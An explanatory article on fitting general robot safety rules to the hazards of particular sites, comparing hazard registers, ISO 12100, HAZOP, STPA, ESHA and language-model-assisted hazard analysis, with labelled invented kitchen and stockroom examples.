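# Fitting general robot safety rules to the hazards of a particular home or workplace

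## What general robot rules leave open at a particular site

Some robots now run on a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad collections of text and images. Such a robot can follow spoken instructions in places its makers have never visited. Developers try to keep it from hurting people by giving it general rules. The best known of these is Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. That law doesn't identify which stove in a particular home could burn someone or which bottle could poison them. Fitting general rules to a site means working out what they require given its objects, people and exits. Safety engineers have long done this by hand, searching a site for hazards and keeping a list of them. More recently, robotics researchers have had models write the rules instead.

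### Two example sites and one instruction

Two invented sites illustrate the problem. The first is a family kitchen with a gas hob, a two-year-old who has learned to climb, and a cupboard under the sink where the parents keep bleach and drain cleaner behind a child latch. The second is a shop's stockroom with high racking along both walls, a forklift lane down the middle and an emergency exit at the far end. The same invented robot works in both, with the same general rules set at the factory. It has a wheeled base, one arm, a camera and a foundation model that turns spoken requests into movements.

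Suppose someone hands this robot a bottle of drain cleaner and says "put this on the shelf". The nearest shelf is at knee height. A careful storekeeper would want the bottle there in the stockroom, because a leak at head height can drip into somebody's eyes. In the kitchen, it is about the worst place for the bottle because the toddler can reach it. The robot's grip, speed and arm path are the same in both rooms, and a collision check would pass both. If the object were a folded tea towel and the shelf hung just above the lit hob, the hazard would be fire.

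Robotics researchers call this side of the problem semantic safety, meaning the common-sense limits that depend on what things are and who is nearby, rather than limits on speed, force or distance. There are far too many of these common-sense limits to list. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, separates three dimensions of robot safety. Action safety covers physical feasibility and compliance with constraints, decision safety covers whether an act is appropriate in its context, and human-centered safety covers fit with people's intentions and norms. The drain cleaner on the low kitchen shelf passes on action safety but fails on decision safety. The paper also notes that classical robotics mostly assumed constraints that engineers could fix in advance, such as the geometric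 bounds of a collision zone.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how little a robot's movement reveals about whether its task is dangerous. They built pairs of simulated tasks that need the same motor skill in the same setting and differ only in what makes one of them dangerous. In one pair, the robot places a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. They also trained a model for a real robot arm on safe tasks only. The arm completed 46.0% of the safe instructions and 39.6% of the matching unsafe ones. When the task was to hand an object to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, it completed 89% of the handovers with safe objects and 82% of those with dangerous ones.

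Chen and colleagues gave the arm no written rules, so the result does not show that written rules would fail. When they added examples of refusal to the training data, unsafe completions on the real arm fell to 0.4% while safe ones held steady at 47.4%. But those examples came from the same family of scenarios as the test, so someone had already identified the hazard. In simulation, the remaining failures clustered where the safe and unsafe versions of a task look nearly alike, as they do when the robot hands something to a baby. The team also tried a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text) as a separate judge of each task. Given both the image and the instruction, it caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the set but none of the property hazards, such as throwing away valuables, so a model's general knowledge may miss hazards that are present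 in a given room.

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues make the wider argument in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026) that a robot needs to recognise when a reasonable request becomes dangerous because of what is in the room. Chatbot developers, by contrast, can treat some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, as harmful in any context. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas, the paper's senior author, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Robey adds that shutting down at preset limits was often enough for older robots, because their designers could anticipate most of the risks. A cap on the arm's force still protects both the toddler and the storekeeper without any information about either, but it doesn't affect where the bottle ends up.

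Context also changes within a single site. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) observe in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* that the same hallway may call for different behaviour when it is crowded, empty or the scene of an emergency. In the stockroom, a box in the forklift lane matters more while the forklift is running. A site rule, one that refers to the particulars of a single site, may therefore have to name conditions as well as places and objects.

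### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard", "danger" and "risk", which people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. The usual definitions come from the International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2010), which engineers know as ISO 12100. The bottle of drain cleaner illustrates these definitions.

- **Harm** is physical injury or damage to health. Here it is a burned mouth and throat.
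- A **hazard** is a potential source of harm: the corrosive liquid.
- A **hazardous situation** is a circumstance in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard. It begins when the robot leaves the bottle on the low shelf and the toddler is in the kitchen.
- A **hazardous event** is an event that can cause harm, in this case the child getting the cap off.
- **Risk** combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The liquid is equally corrosive in the stockroom, but no toddler goes there, so the risk of this particular harm is close to nil.
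- A **protective measure** is anything meant to reduce the risk, and some **residual risk** remains after it.

The robot in this chain created a hazardous situation out of a hazard that was already in the house. Much of what can go wrong with a household robot happens this way, so an inspection of the robot alone, however thorough, would miss it.

ISO divides protective measures into those the designer takes, such as changing the machine, adding guards or supplying warnings, and those the user takes, such as setting working procedures, supervising and training people. The general rules that ship with a robot belong to the first group. A rule such as "cleaning products go back in the cupboard under the sink, and the latch must click" depends on facts that only the household knows, so the user or whoever installs the robot will usually have to write it.

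The standard leaves out damage to property, domestic animals and the environment, so a robot that drops a wedding ring in the bin has caused no "harm" in ISO's sense, although Chen and colleagues count that among their hazards. The standard is under revision. ISO's draft of a second edition of *Safety of machinery* (2025) keeps the core definitions, replaces "protective measure" with "risk reduction measure" and brings artificial intelligence into its scope. According to the draft, the same process can also work for risks to property and animals. In 2026, DIN, the German standards body, still listed the revision of *Safety of machinery* as a draft, open for comment until mid-September.

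### What a hazard register holds

A hazard register, or hazard log, is the maintained record of a site's hazards, often a spreadsheet with one hazard per row. New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, which calls it a risk register, recommends columns for a reference number, a description with the likely cause, the date, the possible consequences, the likelihood, the risk before and after controls, the controls, how to check that they work, and the position responsible. The *Risk assessment template* (2019) from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is simpler. It has spaces for who might be harmed and how, what the business already does, what else it needs to do, who will do it and by when, and the date of the next review.

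Put together, the columns might look like this for one hazard at each of the example sites. All the entries are invented.

| Column | Kitchen | Stockroom |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | K-07 | S-03 |
| Hazard and cause | Drain cleaner within reach; robot leaves it on the low shelf | Blocked emergency exit; robot sets boxes down in front of it |
| Who could come to harm, and how | Toddler swallows it and suffers burns | Staff cannot get out in a fire |
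| Likelihood | Likely | Possible |
| Risk before measures | High | High |
| Protective measure | Latched cupboard; site rule on where cleaning products go | Floor markings; site rule against putting anything down inside them |
| Check that the measure works | Parent tests the latch weekly | Supervisor looks at the start of each shift |
| Risk after measures | Low | Low |
| Person responsible | One named parent | Stockroom supervisor |
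| Next review | In three months, or when the child learns to open the latch | In six months, or when the layout changes |

NZTA asks for descriptions narrow enough to separate very different consequences, such as those of a carriage fire on open track and one in a long tunnel. "Robot puts object in wrong place" would be too broad at both example sites.

A general set of robot rules is much like a model risk assessment. It is a reasonable place to start, but the hazards of the particular site still have to be added. Regulators dealt with this gap long before robots used language models. HSE's *Risk assessment template and examples* (2024) offers sample assessments from typical businesses and warns employers that copying one and adding the company's name would not satisfy the law. A leaflet hosted by Cambridge City Council is a little more permissive. It allows an employer with several similar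 workplaces to write one model assessment for all of them, but the employer must adapt it to the detail of the work and extend it to any hazards that the model omits.

In Britain, employers of five or more people must record their significant findings, according to HSE's *Steps needed to manage risk*. The stockroom may well fall under that duty. The family members who use the kitchen are not employees, so a register there would exist only if the parents or the robot's supplier chose to keep one. HSE also tells employers not to rely purely on paperwork, and the latch recorded in row K-07 still has to be closed.

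### What a robot constitution is

A robot constitution is a list of rules for a robot's behaviour, written in ordinary language. Developers put it in the instructions for the model that controls or checks the robot. A short constitution might contain four rules: do not injure people, keep dangerous substances away from children, do not block escape routes, and ask when unsure.

When the parent says "put this on the shelf", the robot's software gives the model a single input containing the text of the constitution, then a camera image or a description of the scene, then the request. The constitution goes in what developers call the system prompt. The model then produces a plan. In some designs, a second model receives the same rules and the proposed plan, and answers only whether the plan may go ahead. The software repeats this for each new request. The developer can change the rules by editing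 the text, without retraining anything, but the model has to interpret the words afresh each time. A constitution also does not physically prevent an action, as a locked guard on a machine does. Penn Engineering reports that Robey and colleagues recommend constitutions as one of three complementary defences, alongside safety checks at several stages of the robot's software and training data that includes safety information.

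The rule "keep dangerous substances away from children" is correct, but applying it in a particular kitchen requires facts about that kitchen, and the robot can see only some of them. If its camera has a view of the label, the robot can read that a liquid is corrosive. A high chair suggests that a child lives there, even if she is asleep upstairs. But the camera images may not show that the cupboard latch is broken or that the child has learned to push a stool up to the counter, even though her parents know both.

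### From general rule to site rule

One way to supply those facts is a structured hazard analysis, in which people search the site by a fixed procedure, such as a checklist, and keep a written record. ISO 12100 sets out such a procedure for machinery. ACT Government's *How to Manage Work Health and Safety Risks* (2025), a code of practice for workplaces in the Australian Capital Territory, sets out four steps: identify the hazards, assess the risks where necessary, control them, and review both the hazards and the controls. The law there requires employers to consult workers at each step, so far as is reasonably practicable, on the grounds that people who do a job are more likely to know its hazards. In the stockroom, this would mean walking along the racking with the forklift driver. The findings go into the register, and where the best available measure is a limit on the robot's behaviour,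 somebody writes a site rule. Row S-03, for example, records the hazard behind the rule against putting boxes down by the exit.

The other way is to have a model produce the rules from data or from a scene, without a person deriving them from a hazard analysis. These are called learned rules. Some are written before the robot starts work. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generate whole constitutions from real-world data, in a project that also draws on images and hospital injury reports. Other systems produce rules on the spot, from camera images or from the robot's world model (its current record of the objects, people and areas around it). Ravichandran and colleagues built a robot that is meant to take care around an operating forklift and to recognise that a barrier of cones marks a prohibited area, using what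 it sees and without anyone listing these hazards beforehand. In the stockroom, such a system would observe the forklift lane and write its own rule about when to cross.

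## Finding a site's hazards by structured analysis

People can begin a structured hazard analysis before the robot has seen the site. The analysis may lead to a rule for the robot, but there is often a better option.

### The procedure in ISO 12100

ISO 12100 lists five steps for a machine's designer to follow in a fixed order. An installer can apply the same steps to a kitchen.

1. **Set the limits of the machine.** These cover its use, the space it works in and its working life. They include reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use that the designer didn't intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. The kitchen robot fetches things and puts them away, in the kitchen and hall, for perhaps five years. A toddler riding on its base is foreseeable misuse.
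2. **Identify the hazards and the hazardous situations.** The standard has an annex of examples to prompt the search.
3. **Estimate the risk** of each one.
4. **Evaluate the risk**, which means deciding whether it needs reducing.
5. **Remove the hazard or reduce the risk** with protective measures.

The designer then repeats the analysis if necessary, because a safety measure can create a new hazard. For example, a gate across the kitchen doorway keeps the toddler away from the hob, but her grandfather may trip over it.

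ISO also tells designers to assume that a hazard with no protective measure will eventually hurt someone. This rules out the argument, common in such meetings, that nobody would be so careless. When aims conflict, safety comes first, then the machine's ability to do its job, its ease of use and finally its cost.

The procedure dates from before robots ran on foundation models. ISO's first draft of the revised standard adds the evolving behaviour of artificial intelligence to what a designer considers when identifying hazards. This would be relevant to the kitchen robot each time its maker updates the model. The wording may still change. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, a second draft failed its vote on 28 October 2025, and a third has followed.

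### Which measures come first

ISO ranks inherently safe design first among protective measures. This means changing the machine or the way it operates so that the hazard disappears or the risk falls. Where that isn't enough, the designer adds safeguards, such as a physical guard or a device that stops the machine when someone comes near. The last measure is information for the user about any remaining risk, such as a warning label or a manual. ISO also ranks measures the designer builds in above those the user has to take, because built-in measures usually work better.

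For a robot that carries pans, a limit on how much weight the arm can lift would be a design measure. A sensor that stops the base when a child approaches would be a safeguard, and a page in the manual about hot liquids would be information.

A rule in a robot constitution does not fit neatly into this ranking, because it is an instruction to a model instead of to the user. A cautious analyst would probably rank it with the warnings, since both depend on a reader interpreting the words correctly and acting on them. On that view, the rule "keep hot things away from children" belongs near the end of the list of measures, after the analyst has asked whether the robot needs to handle hot things at all.

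When a safeguard depends on a control system, the designer must decide how reliable that system needs to be. A companion standard, ISO 13849-1, grades reliability in five performance levels, from a to e. Level a allows less than one dangerous failure of a safety function in 10,000 hours of operation, level d less than one in a million hours, and level e less than one in ten million. Designers determine the required performance level from the risk, by asking whether an injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed seldom or often, and whether a person could get out of the way.

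Suppose a bumper switch stops the robot's base on contact, and that without it the base could crush a hand against a cupboard. The injury is serious, and people are near the robot all day at both sites. The stockroom gets level d because a storekeeper can usually pull away in time, while the kitchen gets level e because nobody can count on a two-year-old to do that. A switch that is good enough for the stockroom may therefore be inadequate on the same robot in the kitchen.

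Performance levels depend partly on known failure rates for components. A designer has no comparable rate for a model misreading an instruction, so it is hard to see how a rule in a constitution could qualify for a performance level in the usual way. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, already advises against using AI to correct faults at the upper three of its four integrity levels, as Guiochet notes in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016).

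### HAZOP: guidewords applied to a robot action

Analysts need the most help with the second step, identifying hazards. When they simply try to think of accidents that could happen in a kitchen, they tend to come up with ones they have already heard of. Chemical engineers developed HAZOP, short for "hazard and operability", in the 1970s to make the search more systematic. Analysts combine a property of the process, such as temperature, with a guideword, such as "more", to describe a deviation, in this case a temperature that is too high. They then ask what could cause the deviation, what would follow from it and what would prevent it.

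Guiochet starts from diagrams of the robot's tasks, because a robot has no single flow or temperature to work through, and applies the guidewords to the conditions each task requires and to the exchanges between robot and person. One study covered MIRAS, a motorised walker that helps frail people stand up. Before it starts, the walker needs enough battery charge to lift the patient and lower them again. Applying the guideword "no" to this condition, the analysts found that the robot could start lifting on a low battery, stop partway and let the patient fall. They recommended working out the worst-case power consumption in advance and relying only on the lower bound of the battery estimate. With "other than", they found that the robot could register a sufficient charge as low and fail to start, leaving the patient confused but unhurt.

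One action in the example kitchen is "carry the pasta pan from the hob to the sink". "More" suggests that the arm moves faster than intended and boiling water slops over the side. "Other than" suggests that the pan ends up in the wrong place, perhaps on the edge of the worktop with its handle sticking out. "Late" suggests the least obvious hazard, in which the toddler walks into the robot's path, the collision check stops the base, and the arm is left holding a pan of boiling water above her. An engineer looking only for broken components would probably miss this hazard, because no part has failed.

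Guiochet reports three such studies. The counts below combine deviations from the task conditions and from the exchanges between person and robot.

| Project | Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations the analyst interpreted | Hazards listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS | Mobile arm in workshops and factories | 1,694 | 768 | 21 |
| MIRAS | Walker for frail people | 993 | 297 | 16 |
| SAPHARI | Mobile arm carrying part boxes in a factory | 2,520 | 152 | 28 |

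On each project, one analyst did most of the work, a colleague revised the tables, and robotics and domain experts checked the resulting hazards and recommendations. The analysts' judgement mattered a great deal. The PHRIENDS analyst interpreted 45% of the deviations and the SAPHARI analyst 6%, although both robots were mobile arms working among factory staff. Differences between the diagrams may explain part of this gap. The SAPHARI hazard list was still longer, because many deviations lead to the same hazard and an analyst who misses one route to it can find another. Guiochet regards this redundancy as harmless and says that no single technique, including HAZOP, finds every hazard.

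### STPA: unsafe commands and their causes

The hazard to the toddler under the pan arises from software and a person both behaving as expected. Many established methods handle such cases poorly. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) divides the older techniques into those that rely heavily on expert brainstorming and those that focus on failed components, and finds both less suited to unsafe interactions between people and automation.

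System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, came out of Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. Analysts first state the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Next they draw a control structure, a diagram of the commands each person or machine sends, where those commands go, and what feedback comes back. They then check each command for unsafe control actions and look for the causes of any they find.

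In the stockroom, the supervisor gives the robot a task, the foundation model sends the command "cross the forklift lane" to the motion controller, and the camera returns a view of the lane. The forklift driver controls a separate machine and can only watch what the robot does. The command to cross can be unsafe in four ways:

- The model doesn't give it when the robot needs to move, so the robot waits at the end of the lane and blocks the emergency exit.
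- The model gives it while the forklift is approaching.
- The command comes too late, after the gap in the traffic has closed.
- The robot stops carrying it out too soon and halts in the middle of the lane.

The last of these can happen even when the robot's protective stop works as designed. The robot detects the forklift and stops, but the driver expected it to keep going and has to brake hard, and a box slides off the forks. The analysts might also find that the racking hides the forklift from the camera until the robot has set off, or that no signal tells the driver whether the robot will give way. A better motor or a more reliable stop button would not fix any of these problems.

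The results depend on what the diagram includes. If the control structure shows only a robot, a supervisor and a driver, the analysis can miss hazards involving a courier who comes in by the back door for a signature.

### Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis

Researchers at Bristol Robotics Laboratory came across this problem by accident. They were contributing to ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots, and wanted more hazards for its list. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes how they analysed a design for a robot waiter in six sessions between April and June 2011. They used guidewords from SHARD, a HAZOP variant for software: omission, commission, early, late, coarse error and subtle error.

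The sessions produced usable safety requirements, such as sensors on the arm to keep it from hitting the bar. But the discussion kept moving from the guidewords to what the robot might meet. The team could not judge how serious it was for the robot to cross the room too fast until they had decided whether it would hit a chair, which would fall over, or a child, who could be seriously injured. The guidewords worked well for finding faults inside the robot but were almost no help with the café around it. Dogramadzi and colleagues also worried that a set of guidewords that looked complete might persuade a manufacturer that its analysis was complete.

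The Bristol team concluded that a robot has mission tasks and non-mission tasks. Mission tasks are the ones in its specification, such as taking an order and fetching a drink. Non-mission tasks are everything else it must do to avoid hurting anybody, such as getting round a guide dog or a puddle. On a driverless railway, engineers fence off the track so that non-mission encounters are rare. Nobody can do that in a café, and the non-mission tasks there may well outnumber the mission tasks. The earlier robot studies the team looked at, including published work on the MIRAS walker, covered only hazards connected with normal operation and not those from unrelated objects in the room.

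Their answer was Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), whose guidewords describe the surroundings instead of the machine. A list of particular objects would never end, so the team classified things by abstract properties a robot's sensors might detect, such as shape and movement. The headings below are theirs, slightly condensed, and the examples come from the two invented sites.

| Guideword | In the kitchen | In the stockroom |
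|---|---|---|
| *Environmental features* | | |
| Areas | Kitchen, hall | Racking aisles, loading door |
| Surfaces | Wet tiles | Dusty concrete |
| Terrain features | Doorway, low window | Emergency exit |
| Ambient conditions | Steam, low evening sun | Cold, dim lighting |
| Other features | Anything the first four miss | The same |
| *Obstacles and simple objects* | | |
| Point | Gas flame | Exposed cable end |
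| Linear | Phone charger lead | Edge of the loading dock |
| Surface | Spilt rice | Loose plastic wrap |
| Volumetric, fixed | Fridge | Racking |
| Volumetric, movable | The toddler's stool | Pallet, trolley |
| Volumetric, moving without purpose | Rolling ball | Box falling from a shelf |
| *Agents* | | |
| Automatic systems | Dishwasher door that opens itself | Roller shutter |
| Other robots | Robot vacuum cleaner | Cleaning robot |
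| Animals | Cat | Guard dog |
| Humans | Toddler, grandfather | Driver, courier |

For every entry, the analysts fill in a worksheet row with what the robot would normally do with the object, how that could go wrong, the consequence and possible safety measures. Under "humans", for example, the toddler in the kitchen normally walks past the parked robot. She might instead climb on it, because its base is about as high as her stool, and if it is parked beside the cooker, she could then reach the hob. A HAZOP of the robot's tasks would be unlikely to cover this, because the robot is not performing a task at the time. The courier missing from the STPA diagram also falls under one of the headings.

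The Bristol trials were small. In September 2011, four people spent less than two hours applying ESHA to the robot waiter. One row of their worksheet covered water or broken glass on the floor, which could make the robot slip and fall. Another covered a doorstep, where the robot could topple onto someone. They proposed measures including slower travel, a sensor pointing at the floor and a venue without small steps. The group found many safety requirements in that time, but needed help from the method's inventors to finish and left out one column of the worksheet because they found it hard to fill.

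A second exercise at the same workshop was about a search-and-rescue robot. The participants, who had no previous training in hazard analysis, considered burning rooms and the edge of a vertical drop. For the drop, they suggested hooks on the back of the robot, an explosive bolt to anchor it, and a long body with its weight in the middle. The ideas were inventive, but nobody involved in the rescue-robot work had enough experience of rescue operations to judge confidently whether the list of hazards was good.

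The largest trial was a 2012 master's dissertation on a robot to guide elderly residents round a care home. The student listed carpets, mirrors, leaking gas, people on stretchers, children playing with the robot and much else, and completed full worksheets for some of these. The staircase worksheet has 12 safety measures, sorted into inherent measures, safeguards and instructions to users. The sorting isn't always convincing. For example, it classes a caution sign on the wall as an inherent measure, whereas ISO would class it as information for use. Dogramadzi and colleagues admit that a domain expert might challenge some entries. The student compiled the list mostly alone, by brainstorming, and did not survey a real care home.

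The article prints sample rows from all three trials but gives no total number of entries, so the count cannot be compared with the 16 to 28 hazards in the HAZOP studies. The trials also did not measure what the participants had missed. They show that newcomers can use the guidewords with help, and that the guidewords direct attention to things outside the robot's task. The team has yet to test their larger claim, that ESHA can cover every reasonably foreseeable hazard at a site, and left this for a future full-scale study.

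Seven years later, that claim was still unsettled. In *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021) report that participants in further workshops generally responded favourably, though most were robotics researchers and students, not safety practitioners. All applications so far had been small or partial. Harper and Caleb-Solly concede that nobody had derived the guidewords from first principles, so there was no rigorous basis for calling the set complete. In practice, the possible combinations of features also soon become too many to work through.

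They planned to rebuild the guidewords on a formal ontology, a logical classification of the kinds of things and events that exist. They expected to complete its most abstract layer but thought the lower layers would have gaps, because there may be no end to the roads that can be built from bends, junctions and straight sections. An incomplete ontology would still be useful, because analysts could see where the gaps were.

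The Bristol team, Dogramadzi and colleagues, believed that designers could analyse hazards in advance by hand for a simple robot with a few tasks in a predictable place. For more sophisticated robots in many places, they expected the cost of this to become prohibitive, and suggested that the robot would have to identify new features as it worked and develop safety functions for them. They proposed storing the ESHA guidewords in the robot so that it could extend the analysis people had made. Developers of learned rules now attempt something similar, but in the Bristol proposal the robot would also start from a written human analysis.

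### Ethical hazards in assistive robots

The examples so far all end in physical injury, but an assistive robot can also reduce someone's privacy or confidence. These harms are easy to leave out of a hazard register focused on burns and falls. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts HAZOP to look for them. Each of its seven guidewords (more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition and never) describes a difference between what the robot does and what its user expects.

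Five people who co-wrote the paper tried the method on Ari, a humanoid robot, in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. One of Ari's functions was to offer a video call with a relative when the user seemed lonely. Applying the guideword "more" to this function, the group imagined Ari offering too often and sometimes misreading the user's face, until the user began to doubt their own feelings. The group identified 21 ethical hazards. Two of them, including this loss of confidence, were missing from BS 8611, the British standard on robot ethics. The group ran out of time before covering all the guidewords and functions. Because the method's inventors were the only participants, the result is weak evidence of how well a family or care team would use it.

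### What it costs, and what the guidewords can't supply

Guiochet puts each HAZOP study at less than half a person-month. If that is 80 hours, the SAPHARI analyst had under two minutes for each deviation, even if drawing the diagrams took no time. The Bristol waiter team covered only part of the design in six sessions because a full analysis would have taken too long. A firm with a stockroom might pay for two weeks of an engineer's time, but a family is very unlikely to. A family would probably spend an afternoon at most working through the ESHA headings with a notebook. The expense is one reason researchers have tried using language models to draft the tables.

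Spending more hours on the analysis would not remove its dependence on imagination. Guidewords help analysts decide where to look, but they still have to think of the possible accidents themselves. The guideword "humans" may bring the toddler to mind, but it takes a parent to add that she has started pushing her stool up to the counter, and somebody has to realise that she might climb on the robot too. Dogramadzi and colleagues found domestic robots easier to analyse than rescue robots because most people know what goes on in a home. The best people to analyse the kitchen may therefore be a parent with a good checklist and someone who knows what the robot can do.

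### Three finished register rows

The three rows below come from the worked examples, and all their scores are invented. Severity runs from 1 (first aid at home) through 2 (a visit to the doctor) and 3 (hospital treatment or lasting injury) to 4 (death). Likelihood is how often the harm itself is expected to happen, from 1 (less than once in 20 years) through 2 (once in 5 to 20 years) and 3 (once in 1 to 5 years) to 4 (more than once a year). The risk score is severity multiplied by likelihood. At 8 or above, the robot does not do the task until someone has reduced the risk. From 4 to 7, the person responsible reduces the risk further if they reasonably can and signs for the risk that remains.

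| Column | K-08 | K-09 | S-04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found with | HAZOP, "other than" | ESHA, "humans" | STPA, stopped too soon |
| Hazard and cause | Boiling water; robot leaves pan on edge of worktop | Lit hob; parked robot serves as a step | Moving forklift; robot halts in its lane |
| Who could come to harm, and how | Toddler pulls the handle and scalds herself | Toddler climbs up and burns her hands | Driver brakes and the load falls on a colleague |
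| Severity × likelihood before measures | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Protective measures | Arm cannot lift more than 1.5 kg; site rule: take nothing off the hob | Charging dock in the hall; site rule: wait there when idle | Robot's stock on one side of the lane, so it crosses less; forklift tag that keeps it from entering; site rule: once in the lane, continue unless someone is in the way |
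| Check that the measures work | Installer tests the arm with a full pan of cold water | Parent looks before lighting the hob | Supervisor tests the tag weekly |
| Severity × likelihood after measures | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Person responsible | One named parent | One named parent | Stockroom supervisor |
| Next review | In six months, or after a software update | In three months, or if the dock moves | In six months, or when the layout changes |

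In each row, the site rule comes after a measure that doesn't depend on the model's understanding. The weight limit in K-08 stops the arm from lifting a full pasta pan even if the model mistakes it for a salad bowl. The rule is still needed because a small pan of hot milk would be light enough to lift.

Row S-04 needed a second pass. The tag must stop the robot only at the edge of the lane, because stopping it halfway across would recreate the hazard the tag was meant to prevent. The score of 4 is also less reassuring than it looks, because multiplying likelihood by severity can give a very rare death the same score as an occasional injury that needs a doctor. The supervisor still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or keep the robot out of the lane while the forklift is in use.

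## Using language models to draft the hazard analysis

Much of the work behind a hazard register is routine, such as combining every guideword with every task, writing down what might follow and scoring each entry. A language model can fill in such a table in minutes. Several research groups have tried this while still following the procedure of ISO 12100, HAZOP or STPA and, in most cases, having a person check the result. Work on ISO 12100 applies directly to factory robots because the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-1, requires a risk assessment in accordance with ISO 12100, as *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes.

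### What goes wrong with "list the hazards"

The quickest way to use a model is to ask it for a list. If the parent types "list the hazards of a robot in our kitchen", the answer will probably include burns, trips, pinched fingers and electric shock. These are real hazards, but they apply to most kitchens. The list is unlikely to include the toddler's stool or the broken latch, because the parent didn't mention them.

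The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS describes further problems in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*. Free-form answers vary in structure, and engineers find it hard to trace an entry to the information behind it or to review the list systematically. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) adds that models cite safety standards that don't apply or don't exist, and write requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

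More specific instructions help with some of this. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 21 instructions for hazard analysis, including one against inventing facts and one asking for measurable limits, and tested them on 20 requests designed to provoke bad answers. With these instructions, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference.

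### From site description to accepted hazard

Fraunhofer has built two tools, the Hazard Identification Tool and the HARA Assistant (HARA stands for hazard analysis and risk assessment), which divide the job into phases and require an engineer's review along the way. In the stockroom, the work might go like this:

1. **The engineer describes the site** in a few sentences: one robot, one forklift, racking along both walls, an emergency exit at the far end.
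2. **The model turns this into a fuller description**, with a list of what the system should do. The engineer corrects it before going on. If the model has assumed that the forklift only runs at night, this is the time to catch the mistake.
3. **The model proposes hazards** from the corrected description, using standard hazard categories and a fixed format.
4. **The engineer accepts, edits or rejects each hazard**, removes duplicates and asks for another round if necessary.
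5. **The model suggests ratings** for severity, exposure, probability and the chance of avoiding harm. The HARA Assistant uses them to calculate a safety integrity level, which, like a performance level, states how reliable a safeguard must be. The engineer checks the ratings before anyone relies on them.

The Hazard Identification Tool also uses retrieval, looking up relevant safety information and adding it to the model's prompt. According to Fraunhofer IKS, engineers can check fixed-format entries faster than long prose and compare them more easily between rounds. The review points also make clear which decisions belong to the engineer.

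Step 4 might produce the following decisions. The entries are invented.

| Model's candidate | Engineer's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift hits robot in its lane | Accept | Fits the site |
| Boxes on floor obstruct staff | Edit to "boxes in front of the emergency exit" | Too broad to suggest a measure |
| Forklift battery leaks acid | Reject | This forklift runs on gas |
| None | Add "racking hides forklift from robot's camera" | The driver mentioned it |

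The engineer could easily miss the last row, because reviewing a list of candidate hazards doesn't prompt anyone to look for hazards missing from it. As a precaution, the engineer and the driver could write their own short list before they read the model's.

### Which hazards the models found

Studies of these drafts measure whether the model found the hazards, whether it rated the risks correctly, and how closely its text resembled an expert's. A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

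Fraunhofer tried its structured workflow on a small case of people and machines working together in manufacturing. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, a short abstract, reports that the workflow produced better hazard lists than an off-the-shelf model and took less expert effort than traditional workshops, but that its results were less complete than those of experts alone.

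*Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) reports better coverage. The free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-4-Turbo, analysed four machines under ISO 12100: a motorised gate, a driverless transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a rotary printing press. Experts compared its answers with analyses published by Germany's statutory accident insurers. ChatGPT covered 90 to 100% of the hazards, and analysing the transport vehicle took about 35 minutes instead of 90.

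But the prompts contained much of the answer. The gate prompt included an instruction for ChatGPT to focus on crushing and shearing as the gate closes, which are the main hazards in the published analysis. The printing press prompt described all three of the published safety functions. These cues are similar to the ones that Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, picked up from people.

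In *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly*, Alenjareghi, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) combined STPA with failure mode and effects analysis, a method for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Their case study was dismantling an electric vehicle's battery module. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The best set-up, GPT-4.1 with retrieval from a structured store of safety standards, had a hazard recall of 92%. Recall ordinarily means the share of hazards on a reference list that the model identifies, so missing a hazard that isn't on the list would not lower the score.

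Models did worse when they had to carry out a whole systems analysis alone. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini apply STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which looks at how ordinary variations in several activities can combine to cause an accident. Both models failed to reason about the system as a whole and did not follow up on their own earlier answers. Failing to follow up is a serious fault in STPA because each step builds on the one before. For example, a model that lists unsafe commands without using the control diagram could leave out the forklift driver.

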